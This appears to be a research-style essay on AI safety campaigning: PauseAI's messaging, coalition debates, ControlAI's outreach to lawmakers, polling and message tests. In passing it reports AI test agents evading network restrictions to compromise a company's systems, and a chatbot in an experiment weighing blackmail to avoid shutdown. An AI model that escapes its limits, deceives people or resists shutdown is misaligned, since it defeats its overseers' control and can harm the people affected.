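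The usual reply is that people who fear extinction may be too few to win alone. If so, a coalition that slows AI down for mixed reasons could leave them better off than a campaign that focuses only on extinction and achieves nothing. A pause is also easier for groups with different concerns to support than most alternatives. Registers of advanced chips and mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities may be excellent policy, but people with other concerns, such as voice actors, seem unlikely to march for them.

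Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, would rather not build a mass movement. He told Transformer for *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) that the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both. He also fears that AI safety would become an "omnicause" that takes on everybody's complaints and then drops extinction when negotiations start. Transformer replied that extinction already ranked last among the public's AI worries in a 2025 survey by the research group Seismic, so it may need to be combined with other concerns to get into a bill at all.

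Leicht's objection is harder to answer than that reply suggests. A coalition can fairly easily add extinction to its list of grievances, but other members would happily trade it away for a chatbot rule. Keeping it in the final text of a law requires someone in the negotiations who refuses to make that trade.

PauseAI Global aims to build a group of people who care about catastrophic risk in particular. Da Rui and Fournes want legislators to see that such voters exist, and they say they designed the organisation to resist drift. They call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal" and would drop it if something better came along. But they think volunteers need one clear demand, because nobody can rally behind a hedged list of options.

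They borrow a test from Charles Tilly, a sociologist of protest, who thought that political leaders take notice of movements that display worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. By this test, a coalition like PauseAI US should have an advantage in numbers, while a group that puts extinction first should have one in unity. Politicians would also find the second group's message harder to misread, whereas a legislator who receives a thousand letters about electricity bills will try to do something about the bills rather than about extinction.

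Putting extinction first shuts some people out. In 2026, one person who was sceptical about extinction but seriously worried about the harms AI already does wrote that they would never join a movement devoted solely to extinction, because they thought its arguments were wrong and its warnings helped companies with their marketing. They would have joined one about the harms they could see. PauseAI US has room for that person, while PauseAI Global more or less accepts losing them as part of its strategy.

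### The Online Safety Act as a precedent

The most developed case for starting with near-term harms is a 2026 essay by a technology founder who was new to AI safety. The founder argued that campaigners lead with extinction, the warning that moved the fewest people in a British trial by Social Change Lab, when they could begin with harms that are specific and close to home. The founder's main precedent for this approach was Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023.

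That story begins with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died in 2017 after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide. Her father spoke publicly about the role of Instagram's algorithm, and in 2022 a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. The founder says public discussion moved from bad posts that teenagers should avoid to the bad design choices companies make. Parliament then passed a law that covered much more than one platform or one kind of content.

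The law expanded after it passed. Ministers can add new priority offences, and the regulator, Ofcom, can extend its codes of practice without a new act. By 2026 the government had extended the Act to AI chatbots and added a 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images. More than half a million people signed a petition to repeal it, but Parliament debated repeal and rejected it. The founder attributes the law's durability to the public's concern for children, whichever party is in power. On this view, a law that first covered children and AI companions could later require the testing, incident reporting and independent oversight that the most powerful models need.

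The precedent is good evidence that anger about a particular harm can get a law passed, and that a legal framework can expand once it exists. It is weaker evidence for the gateway argument. Ministers and officials broadened the law, but nobody has shown that parents who campaigned over self-harm content went on to worry about terrorism or fraud online, let alone about anything as remote from their original concern as extinction.

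Some of the breadth also came from outside the original grievance. The government's 2019 proposals already covered terrorism and disinformation as well as harm to children. In 2022, ministers dropped planned duties on material that was legal but harmful to adults, but kept strong protections for children. This is roughly what Leicht would predict, because the part they kept had the most sympathetic victims and the part they dropped was broader.

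The Act also regulates services that people can already use. It can require a company to assess risks, remove content or check a user's age, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a more powerful system. Lawmakers would most naturally extend a law about children and chatbots to adults, or to other products for children. To pause training, they would have to add a different kind of rule for a different reason.

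It also took almost six years after Molly Russell's death to pass the Act, and its main duties came into force even later. PauseAI tells its spokespeople that humanity may have less than a decade before superintelligence. Campaigners who believe that cannot comfortably rely on a process whose first stage takes most of a decade.

California offers a closer comparison. In 2025 its legislature passed both a law on AI companion chatbots and SB 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. But SB 53 grew out of a bill aimed directly at catastrophic risks, which Governor Newsom had vetoed the year before, and there is no sign that the chatbot law helped it pass. The founder calls the step from narrow harms to governing advanced AI unproven and says it is the claim most worth testing.

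A campaigner could draw a more limited lesson from the Online Safety Act. If people concerned about catastrophe have a detailed proposal ready when a scandal about children breaks, they may be able to get some of it into the resulting law, perhaps a requirement for independent testing before release. They would need expert drafting and good timing, but they wouldn't have to pretend that chatbots are their main worry.

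### The spokesperson's first sentence

PauseAI's guide for spokespeople treats how to open separately from what to argue. It sets out what any representative should be able to explain to anyone "from a journalist to a neighbour", while another document states the organisation's beliefs more fully. The guide's first instruction on delivery is "Don't lead with science fiction."

Spokespeople should begin with AI that people have already seen, such as software that writes emails, makes images or replaces customer service staff. They should then say that much more powerful systems are coming, that companies are spending tens of billions of dollars on them, that superintelligence could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows how to make it safe.

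The guide's approach resembles the gateway argument, but it uses job losses as evidence of what AI can do rather than as a reason to join. The spokesperson points to a chatbot that does somebody's job, then moves on to the risk of extinction in the same conversation. Listeners learn what PauseAI is about before signing anything, so the approach avoids the charge of fishiness. They also think about an existing machine before being asked to picture one that doesn't exist.

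The later steps are easier to challenge. The guide tells spokespeople that surveys "consistently" show most AI researchers expecting transformative AI within a decade. In surveys from earlier in the 2020s, researchers often gave dates around mid-century, and their answers varied a great deal with the definition used. A journalist who knows this could make an otherwise careful spokesperson look unreliable. The guide also recommends citing the companies' own forecasts, which is safer because anyone can look them up.

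PauseAI's campaigners don't always build up to extinction gradually. Tom Bibby, who handles its communications, told the Islington Tribune for its article *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* that he didn't want people to be frightened, then said that "if anyone builds it, everyone is going to die" was an incredibly likely scenario. Another campaigner in the article talked about law graduates in Germany struggling to find work, and a reader could easily have remembered either point.

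### The volunteers of 2026

Da Rui and Fournes expected growth to come in bursts. They cite the activists Mark and Paul Engler, who describe a "moment of the whirlwind", when an event brings a movement far more people than it normally has and briefly makes unlikely changes possible. A group can use such a moment only if it already exists and knows what to do with newcomers. The argument was partly meant to raise funds. PauseAI had spent under $600,000 in three years, and its money was due to run out in October 2026.

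In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Volunteer sign-ups at PauseAI then doubled to about 100 a week. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that superintelligent AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and 681 people signed up that week. The Guardian reported these figures in October, in an article that Formosa Deportiva reprinted.

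The largest jump accompanied the most explicit warning, but this doesn't clearly show that putting extinction first worked. Coxon was an insider who had given up his job, and a leaflet can't reproduce that. PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin the same week, which would have brought in some volunteers on their own. The figures count people who offered to help, and nobody has published how many were still helping a month later.

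The surge suggests that a group known for warning about extinction can grow. At the start of the period covered by *One year of PauseAI UK* (2026), the British group had never drawn as many as 50 people to a protest. About 1,000 came to its London march in November 2026, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026). But a group with a different message might have grown faster, since the news was frightening people about AI in general.

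People approaching PauseAI don't necessarily share its main concern, either. Joseph Miller, who runs the British group, handed out leaflets outside Brixton tube station that autumn and found it the easiest leafleting he had ever done, with someone stopping to talk every few minutes. Those who stopped were worried about schoolchildren losing the ability to think and about sloppy AI work in the office. Miller heard more about AI "killing everyone" from young people. So the guide's advice to start with what people already see probably suited Brixton, where the news had prompted people to stop.

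### Whether extinction warnings invite violence

In the early hours of 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside the company's headquarters. He had written online about extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's public Discord chat server. PauseAI said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

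Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises warnings of AI doom, said in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that nobody should be surprised when people who keep hearing that extinction is imminent turn to extreme action. She thought young, anxious followers could become radicalised without anyone explicitly calling for violence. This is uncomfortable for campaigners, because some people who believe a few executives are about to kill everyone may see an attack on one of them as self-defence.

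Transformer offered a different explanation, suggesting that the attack might have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad movement that could turn people's fear and anger into political action. On this view, someone who believes the world is ending is more dangerous if they have been offered nothing useful to do. The remedy is more organising, aimed at more people, with concerns about jobs, children and data centres as additional reasons to join.

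Transformer cited the climate movement as evidence that existential warnings needn't lead to violence, since it has talked about catastrophe for decades without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. This weakens Weiss-Blatt's position, but it doesn't show that having a broad movement prevented violence, because climate change also unfolds slowly and has no equivalent of a handful of named people who might end the world by a certain date.

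The suspect is also an awkward example for the diagnosis, because he had found an organisation that offered lawful things to do. Thirty-four messages in two years is not much involvement, and a group with more local meetings might or might not have drawn him in. A single case can't show whether the warnings, the lack of a movement or something in his own life mattered most.

A campaign that focused on bills and jobs instead of extinction would still have to worry about violence from its angriest supporters. In the same month, an attacker fired shots into an Indianapolis politician's home in protest at plans for a data centre, according to the Guardian article that Formosa Deportiva reprinted. In September, vandals smashed windows at an AI institute in Montreal and left graffiti about burning data centres. The people who cheered the attack on Altman's house online were, as far as Transformer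 could tell, mostly outside the AI safety world and angry about billionaires.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned in Fortune against lumping groups that want regulation or a pause with those that want to destroy technology by force. By October he thought more anti-AI violence was quite likely, and that more people might be drawn to it if demands for accountability and democratic control went unanswered. This fits the case for giving people an outlet, provided the outlet sometimes gets results.

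PauseAI's leaders have responded by keeping their distance from militancy. Da Rui and Fournes refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence, and describe their protests as a way to show how many ordinary people care. PauseAI does not allow civil resistance or direct action, even when peaceful. Fournes, its chief executive, told the Guardian that direct action was "extremely counterproductive" because it would let AI companies portray the whole movement as criminal.

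That policy protects the organisation's reputation but leads its more impatient members to leave. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) describes two activists who met through PauseAI, bonded over the direct action it would not permit, and later pursued it in San Francisco. Once such members leave, PauseAI's leaders have less chance of talking them out of anything worse.

Campaigners' wording matters as well as their tactics. John Sherman, a former television producer whose main fear is extinction, argues for the broad approach and says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement but parted with him just over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the right response to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably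 want to shut AI down.

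## Extinction warnings to lawmakers and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence

Other campaigns that warn of extinction or loss of control choose their audiences more carefully than PauseAI, whose volunteers talk to whoever stops at their stall. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute drafted a text for famous people who disagree about almost everything else. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's leaders wrote a book and showed it to national security officials and economists before it went on sale. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has been approaching members of Parliament one at a time. All three groups want to ban superintelligence, whereas PauseAI's main demand is a pause on training.

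### A demand that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice could both sign

The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its preamble, which Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, lists economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; risks to national security; and "even potential human extinction". Extinction comes last, so readers who find it far-fetched have already seen several other reasons to sign.

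The second condition, that the public get a say, also helps the call attract a wider range of signatories. Trade unionists or bishops can sign for that reason, while computer scientists may care mostly about the consensus on safety.

More than 700 scientists, political figures and celebrities had signed the 2025 call to ban superintelligence by launch day, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* later put the total above 50,000. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, signed alongside Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Other signatories included the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a papal adviser on AI and Prince Harry.

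Supporters of the ban differed in their politics and in their reasons. In the October 2025 press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "groom our kids" and turn everyone into "slop junkies". The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous, and Stuart Russell talked about extinction.

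Signatories also disagreed about what they had signed. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an "unequivocal call for a global ban". The definition of superintelligence also varied, from AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks in the preamble to AI that does so on "most" of them in the press release. Companies could cross the second threshold much sooner.

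The Statement also appealed to some people because it did not ask for a pause. Mowshowitz, who signed it, regretted having welcomed the March 2023 letter because opponents had since used that letter to attack anyone who mentioned catastrophic risk. According to the press release, the signatories want controllable AI tools "rather than slowing down AI development". This is awkward for pause campaigners, since the broadest coalition so far formed around a text whose sponsors took care to distinguish it from a pause.

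Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, objected that any policy putting the Statement into practice "would not feel nice to sign". Somebody would have to stop every company and country from building superintelligence, and he thought a global body with that much power could be worse than the problem. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people rightly called for a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement. He has a point, since an inspector can see children working in a factory, but nobody can tell from a half-trained model whether it will become superintelligent.

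Another blogger, Scott Alexander, offered a better defence. He argued that a vague statement lets people find out how many others share their concern before they work out a plan. But this leaves open how many would still agree once they saw the plan.

Ball also said that he would have kept quiet if the Statement had simply said never to build superintelligence. He objected to the condition about proving it safe because he couldn't see how existing research would continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz doubted that Ball would have stayed silent.

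### What the accompanying poll measured

Along with the Statement, the institute released a poll of 2,000 US adults. In it, 64 percent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence".

Tegmark got 95 percent by subtracting the 5 percent who wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible. The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), shows that 16 percent were content with development under current conditions. Tegmark's 95 percent therefore includes about 11 percent who wanted superhuman AI to go through normal business processes, as well as people with no firm view. The 64 percent figure is a much fairer summary.

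Respondents had also just read that many researchers think superhuman AI could arrive within months or even weeks of expert-level AI, that supporters promise enormous benefits and that critics warn of "extreme risks". The poll therefore measures what people think after a short briefing, and is little evidence of what they would bring up with a canvasser.

It also found 73 percent support for slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent for an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. At least 37 percent must have supported both, perhaps because they wanted a pause followed by slow development, or because they agreed with anything that sounded careful.

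Bryson Gillette asked respondents whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. The table shows the percentage who said yes, overall and by their score on a quiz about what AI can already do.

| Risk | All | High score | Moderate score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of humanity | 66 | 79 | 65 | 48 |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 66 | 77 | 66 | 52 |
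| Replacing human decision-making | 65 | 75 | 65 | 49 |
| Power concentrated in its creators | 65 | 75 | 65 | 48 |
| AI improving beyond human intervention | 64 | 75 | 63 | 52 |
| Transformation of society and values | 61 | 66 | 61 | 50 |

The survey's margin of error is 2.2 points, so the first five reasons are statistically tied for the whole sample. The 23 percent who called extinction a bad reason presumably thought it wouldn't happen.

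The quiz gave marks for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, so it partly sorted people by whether they already thought AI was dangerous. A campaigner could therefore be wrong to conclude from the columns that teaching people about AI makes them take extinction seriously.

People can also agree that extinction would be a good reason without worrying about it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) cites a YouGov survey in which 37 percent of Americans were concerned that AI could end the human race, and 74 percent were concerned that it would concentrate power in technology companies.

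### The case for saying it plainly

Nate Soares signed the Statement, though he would have written a different one. His version would be the title of the book he published with Eliezer Yudkowsky in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book starts by arguing that companies can't simply choose what goals an AI will end up with, because they train it rather than write it line by line.

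The authors compare this with evolution, an analogy that Soares also discussed on the Clearer Thinking podcast. Evolution selected our ancestors for having children, but we ended up wanting sex and sweet food, and then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. An AI trained to be helpful could similarly end up with aims its makers never intended. If it were also far more capable than people, it could pursue those aims at our expense and we could not stop it. The authors therefore argue that such a machine has to be prohibited everywhere, because it would kill everyone no matter where it was built.

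Soares gives honesty and credibility as his first reasons for stating the extinction risk plainly. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he describes a dinner where he urged the other guests to tell an elected official what really worried them. The boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he or she was more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

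His third reason is that the remedy has to fit the danger. Soares described SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, as more or less asking companies for annual safety reports. He noticed that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance described regulation as a handicap against China or a favour to big companies, as if AI were an ordinary young industry. He thought the bill's modest request had encouraged that view. A friend who had helped write the bill thought instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both views.

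He cited the response to the book as evidence that bluntness works. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals for an endorsement, and five praised the book strongly while one gave a qualified statement. But these people had a whole book in which to follow the argument. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public.

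An obvious objection is that speaking plainly about extinction loses most listeners. Existential risk ranked last among the public's worries about AI in the Seismic survey that Transformer cited. Even Hank Green, a popular science presenter who made a paid video with ControlAI, leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

Jeffrey Ladish, who runs a research group called Palisade, has had more success with strangers. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer, in *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, that technical vocabulary doesn't work in bars and airports, but when he says "I think we might all die", people swear and ask him to explain. He introduces himself as an AI researcher first, which may affect how they react, and asking for an explanation doesn't mean they accept it.

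Soares also faced objections from people who share much of his concern. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, one reader argued that a tougher SB 1047 would have been easier to attack, and could not think of anyone who would have switched to supporting it. The reader also thought that opinion in Washington had shifted almost entirely because AI had improved, rather than because anyone had spoken more bluntly. Soares replied that, as far as he could remember, he had expected his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public conversation. Whether that trade seems reasonable depends on whether one thinks the weaker bill would have helped.

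Another commenter thought the chance of catastrophe was about 25 percent but felt they could not honestly say that AI development should just stop, because some ways of stopping it could make things worse. They compared that demand to Iranian leftists saying only that the Shah must go. People who are frightened of AI disagree about how likely catastrophe is and what to do about it, so being honest will not always lead them to Soares's message.

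### What British parliamentarians signed

ControlAI began approaching British parliamentarians in December 2024, with about three people working on it and no contacts. By 5 May 2026 it had 125 supporters, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. In August its website, *Superintelligent AI*, still gave the British total as "over 125", alongside more than 30 Canadian lawmakers.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the group, says it briefs lawmakers "without mincing words" (Andrea (2026), in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report*). The statement lawmakers sign is more careful. Signatories first report that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority. They then praise specialised AI for boosting growth and public services, warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to keep its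 promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

An MP could accept every word of that statement without personally expecting AI to kill anyone. It doesn't mention a ban or a pause, and Labour MPs who signed it were asking their own government to keep a promise. But ControlAI lists these lawmakers on its website as supporters of its campaign "on preventing extinction risk from AI", directly below a call to prohibit superintelligence, so a casual visitor would assume they had agreed to more than they did.

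Still, recruiting these politicians was an achievement. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* reports that about 48.5 percent of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a meeting. Some ControlAI staff founded the group that produced this analysis, and politicians who accept a meeting are probably more open to persuasion than those who ignore the email.

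The analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. The closest match is Zero Hour, which won the backing of 246 MPs and peers for a climate and nature bill in about five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI won 125 backers in sixteen months, or 94 a year. But Zero Hour's total covers only Westminster, and on that basis ControlAI managed about 70, which was still faster even though its cause was much less familiar.

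ControlAI is blunter in other countries. Another version of its *Campaign Statement* puts the extinction risk from AI "on par with nuclear war" and calls for Canada to negotiate an international prohibition. One employee had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers by May, and the campaign had about 30 supporters there in August, which suggests a lower success rate than in Britain. This may be because the wording was stronger or because the Canadian campaign was newer.

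By September 2026 some British parliamentarians were willing to go further than the original statement. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, then signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. Their signatures are better evidence of support for a ban than those on the original statement, because the letter asked for one.

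It isn't clear how much ControlAI's briefings contributed to that letter. The letter followed the summer's AI hacking incidents, which had caught lawmakers' attention, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted. But all 125 signatures on the earlier statement predate those incidents, so ControlAI had already persuaded many parliamentarians.

The government rejected the bill. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading for 13 November, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* notes that private members' bills very rarely become law. ControlAI had mostly been talking to backbenchers, while AI companies and their allies talked to ministers. Lgonza counted 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry side from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI.

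### Borrowed audiences

ControlAI also wanted to reach the public, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the group's own YouTube videos from 2025 and 2026 had drawn just over 8,000 views in total. The group then paid established creators. One collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a sponsored episode of Green's programme SciShow got 1.8 million.

Most of that difference comes from the creators' existing audiences. ControlAI paid to reach people who already watched those channels, so the numbers aren't evidence that its message had become more persuasive. A view means that somebody played at least some of a video, whether or not they watched closely or agreed with it.

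Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI risk, made one about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video did poorly at first. After he found a more lurid detail in the research paper and changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", it reached 10 million views. The new title seems to have made most of the difference, though YouTube's recommendations may have helped.

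To measure the effect of the paid videos, ControlAI would need to know how many viewers later wrote to a politician, and whether they would have done so anyway. It does have figures for its mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them British. The British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails, which directly persuaded an estimated five to ten parliamentarians to sign. That is at least a thousand emails per signature, whereas meetings produced about one signature for every two held. The emails may also have made some members more willing to accept a meeting, so the two methods aren't entirely separate.

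Signing is riskier for a politician than holding the same view privately, because ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* page displays supporters' names and faces where voters and party whips can find them. It is much less risky than voting against the government. The number of signatures mainly measures how many politicians think it is safe to appear on the list, and each new name makes signing a little safer for the next politician.

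### The briefing and the street

A briefing suits the extinction argument because it allows time to explain each step. Lawmakers can ask why anyone would build such a thing, or why engineers couldn't switch it off, and the briefer can answer. A passer-by may hear only the conclusion, which sounds much stranger without the argument.

Lawmakers are also used to dealing with national security threats that may never happen, and those who support ControlAI tend to describe the danger from AI in the same language. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt relies on the head of MI5, the government's AI Security Institute and an international scientific report. Lord Clement-Jones, proposing emergency powers to shut AI systems down, talked about stopping "a runaway system" before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *Lords call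 for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

Sobel's bill goes furthest in this direction. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* explains that the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage Britain's security by displacing or circumventing human authorities. This definition avoids arguments about whether a machine is cleverer than a person. But regulators would need to predict what a system could do before anyone finished building it, so the bill also restricts the "precursors" to superintelligence.

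The security framing would probably work less well at protests. It lacks the everyday detail and the named culprit that Ketelaars found protesters respond to, and a phrase like "relevant human authorities" is unlikely to draw many people. Lawmakers can also act at once, by signing a statement or tabling an amendment, whereas one commenter on Soares's essay thought that ordinary people who take an interest in AI risk soon become disillusioned because they can't see how to influence anything.

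Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence the day after the US midterm elections of November 2026. But Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* attributed the backlash against data centres to electricity bills and noise as well as AI itself. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, judged AI to be perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the vote. Politicians can use anger about bills to advance a ban on superintelligence, but voters who wanted lower bills may not defend the ban when companies fight it.

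Briefings have the opposite problem, because a government can refuse 70 parliamentarians with little political risk if few voters are asking for the same thing. Friends of the Earth avoided this in the campaign for a climate law it began in 2005. Around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, 412 MPs signed a motion, and the bill appeared in the government's programme eighteen months after the launch. However, the charity had well over 100 staff, and most people had already heard of climate change.

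## Two message tests that ranked AI harms against each other

ControlAI can tailor a briefing to each MP, but a campaign aimed at the public can't tailor its message to each person. Two tests have compared messages such a campaign could use. In the first, published in November 2025, Americans chose between short messages about AI, and the ones about jobs did best while the ones about extinction came last. In the second, from March 2026, British adults read about different harms before researchers measured how willing they were to act, and environmental harm did best while extinction again came last.

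### Four messages at a time

For the American test, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. They surveyed 1,063 people online on 20 and 21 October 2025, and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

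Their method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 different sets of four messages, picked at random from the 18, and marked the most and least compelling in each set. This kept them from rating every message highly, which people can do on a rating scale like the ones in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments.

With 1,063 people, 15 questions each and four messages per question, the 18 messages made 63,780 appearances between them, or about 3,500 each. The usual way to score a message is:

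score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

If people picked a message as the most compelling in 35 percent of its roughly 3,500 appearances and as the least compelling in 15 percent, it would score +20. If everyone answered at random, both figures would be 25 percent and every message would score zero.

Every vote for a best message comes with a vote for a worst one, so the 18 scores have to average about zero. The scores therefore compare the messages with each other and don't measure whether any of them worked. A message could get a low score even if all 18 would have persuaded people to sign a petition.

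With 3,500 appearances, a message's score should have a margin of error of only two or three points, or somewhat more because the same people answered repeatedly.

A more serious problem for campaigners is that a divisive message and a dull one can get the same score. A message that respondents put first in 30 percent of choices and last in 50 percent scores −20, and so does one they put first in 5 percent and last in 25 percent. A politician who needs a majority might avoid the divisive message, but a protest group that needs a few thousand committed people might much prefer it. The average scores by theme therefore don't show whether Americans were mostly bored by the extinction messages or split over them.

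### What Americans picked

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children. The three messages about children got the most similar scores, so exact wording seems to have mattered least for that topic. In focus groups, people kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots.

Weapons of mass destruction came third, with what Trippenbach and colleagues call modest engagement. People picked messages on the other three themes as least compelling more often than as most compelling, and existential risk did worst.

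The authors conclude that concrete, immediate harms beat abstract, distant ones. Jobs and children fit that conclusion, but weapons of mass destruction don't fit it very well. Few Americans have personal experience of such weapons, and an attack could kill millions of people, yet messages about them beat the ones about inequality. The authors suggest that worries about global security raised the score for weapons. Perhaps people can also picture a bomb or an engineered virus more easily than a machine that escapes human control. In that case, a message about catastrophe might do better if it explained how the catastrophe would happen.

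The mental health theme had only three messages, so a single one could strongly affect its score. "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it lowered the theme's average, and the other two messages averaged zero. The authors still argue that theme matters more than wording. That is probably right for jobs and children, but existential risk could also have scored poorly because its three messages were badly chosen.

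They also compared different kinds of message within a theme. In messages about jobs and children, stating the risk plainly did better than telling people that others agreed with them or telling a vivid story.

The results varied by group:

- **Age:** People aged 65 and over who had adult children responded most strongly to messages about children and jobs. Those aged 25 to 34 were keener than other age groups on inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 on mental health.
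- **Sex:** Women responded more than men to messages about children. Having children mattered less than one might expect, since this was also the second choice of people who had none.
- **Vote:** Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups. The exception was people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth of six. The paper's abstract describes it as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", which overstates the results.

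If 18 to 24-year-olds made up about 12 percent of the sample, as they do of American adults, there were fewer than 130 of them, and the gap between fourth and sixth place could easily be luck. But it fits what Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK found outside Brixton station, where young people were the ones who talked about AI killing everyone. A student group choosing a leaflet would have reason to run its own test.

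None of the 18 messages was about the environment, so Americans couldn't put electricity bills, water or pollution above their jobs. Campaigners therefore can't tell from the test whether a data centre message would have won.

### The British trial

Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, ran a randomised, preregistered trial with 3,467 British adults. The technology founder who used the Online Safety Act as a precedent reported the results in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Participants read about AI harms, and the lab then measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

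The founder does not explain how the lab built the index, which makes the scores hard to interpret. Environmental harm scored exactly 100, so the lab probably set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others to match. If so, the same scores could reflect either a small or a large difference between harms. Suppose the index measures how much each text increased willingness to act, and 40 percent of people would have been willing without reading anything. If the environmental text raised that to 50 percent, the extinction text, which scored 14, would have raised it to about 41 percent, a gap of less than nine percentage points. If the environmental text raised it to 80 percent, the extinction text would have raised it to about 46 percent, a gap of about 34 points.

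The number of people who read about each harm matters too. If the lab kept to its original plan of eight groups, each had about 430 people, and a difference of less than about seven percentage points between two groups on a yes-or-no question could be chance. In the first of the two imaginary cases, the trial would barely have distinguished environmental harm from extinction, and couldn't have distinguished environmental harm from jobs.

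The trial has a big advantage over the American test because it asked people to do something. Over a quarter of participants, at least 867 people, signed a real petition for AI regulation, which makes the answers harder to dismiss as idle talk. However, the founder gives only one figure for the whole sample, so we can't tell which harm produced the most signatures. If people who read about extinction signed nearly as often as the others, the extinction message's low index score would matter much less.

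The petition was also for regulation, and the American researchers asked about taking action on AI in general. A person can want AI regulated without wanting training to stop, so neither test shows which harm would win the most support for a pause. The harm that won the British test is one of the weakest reasons to pause training.

According to the founder, the lab found that three things moved people from concern to action: anger, a sense that the harm was happening now, and concern for other people. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action, which agrees with Klandermans's account of anger as a spur to protest. But this doesn't show that making people angrier would make them act, since people already inclined to act may also have been quicker to anger.

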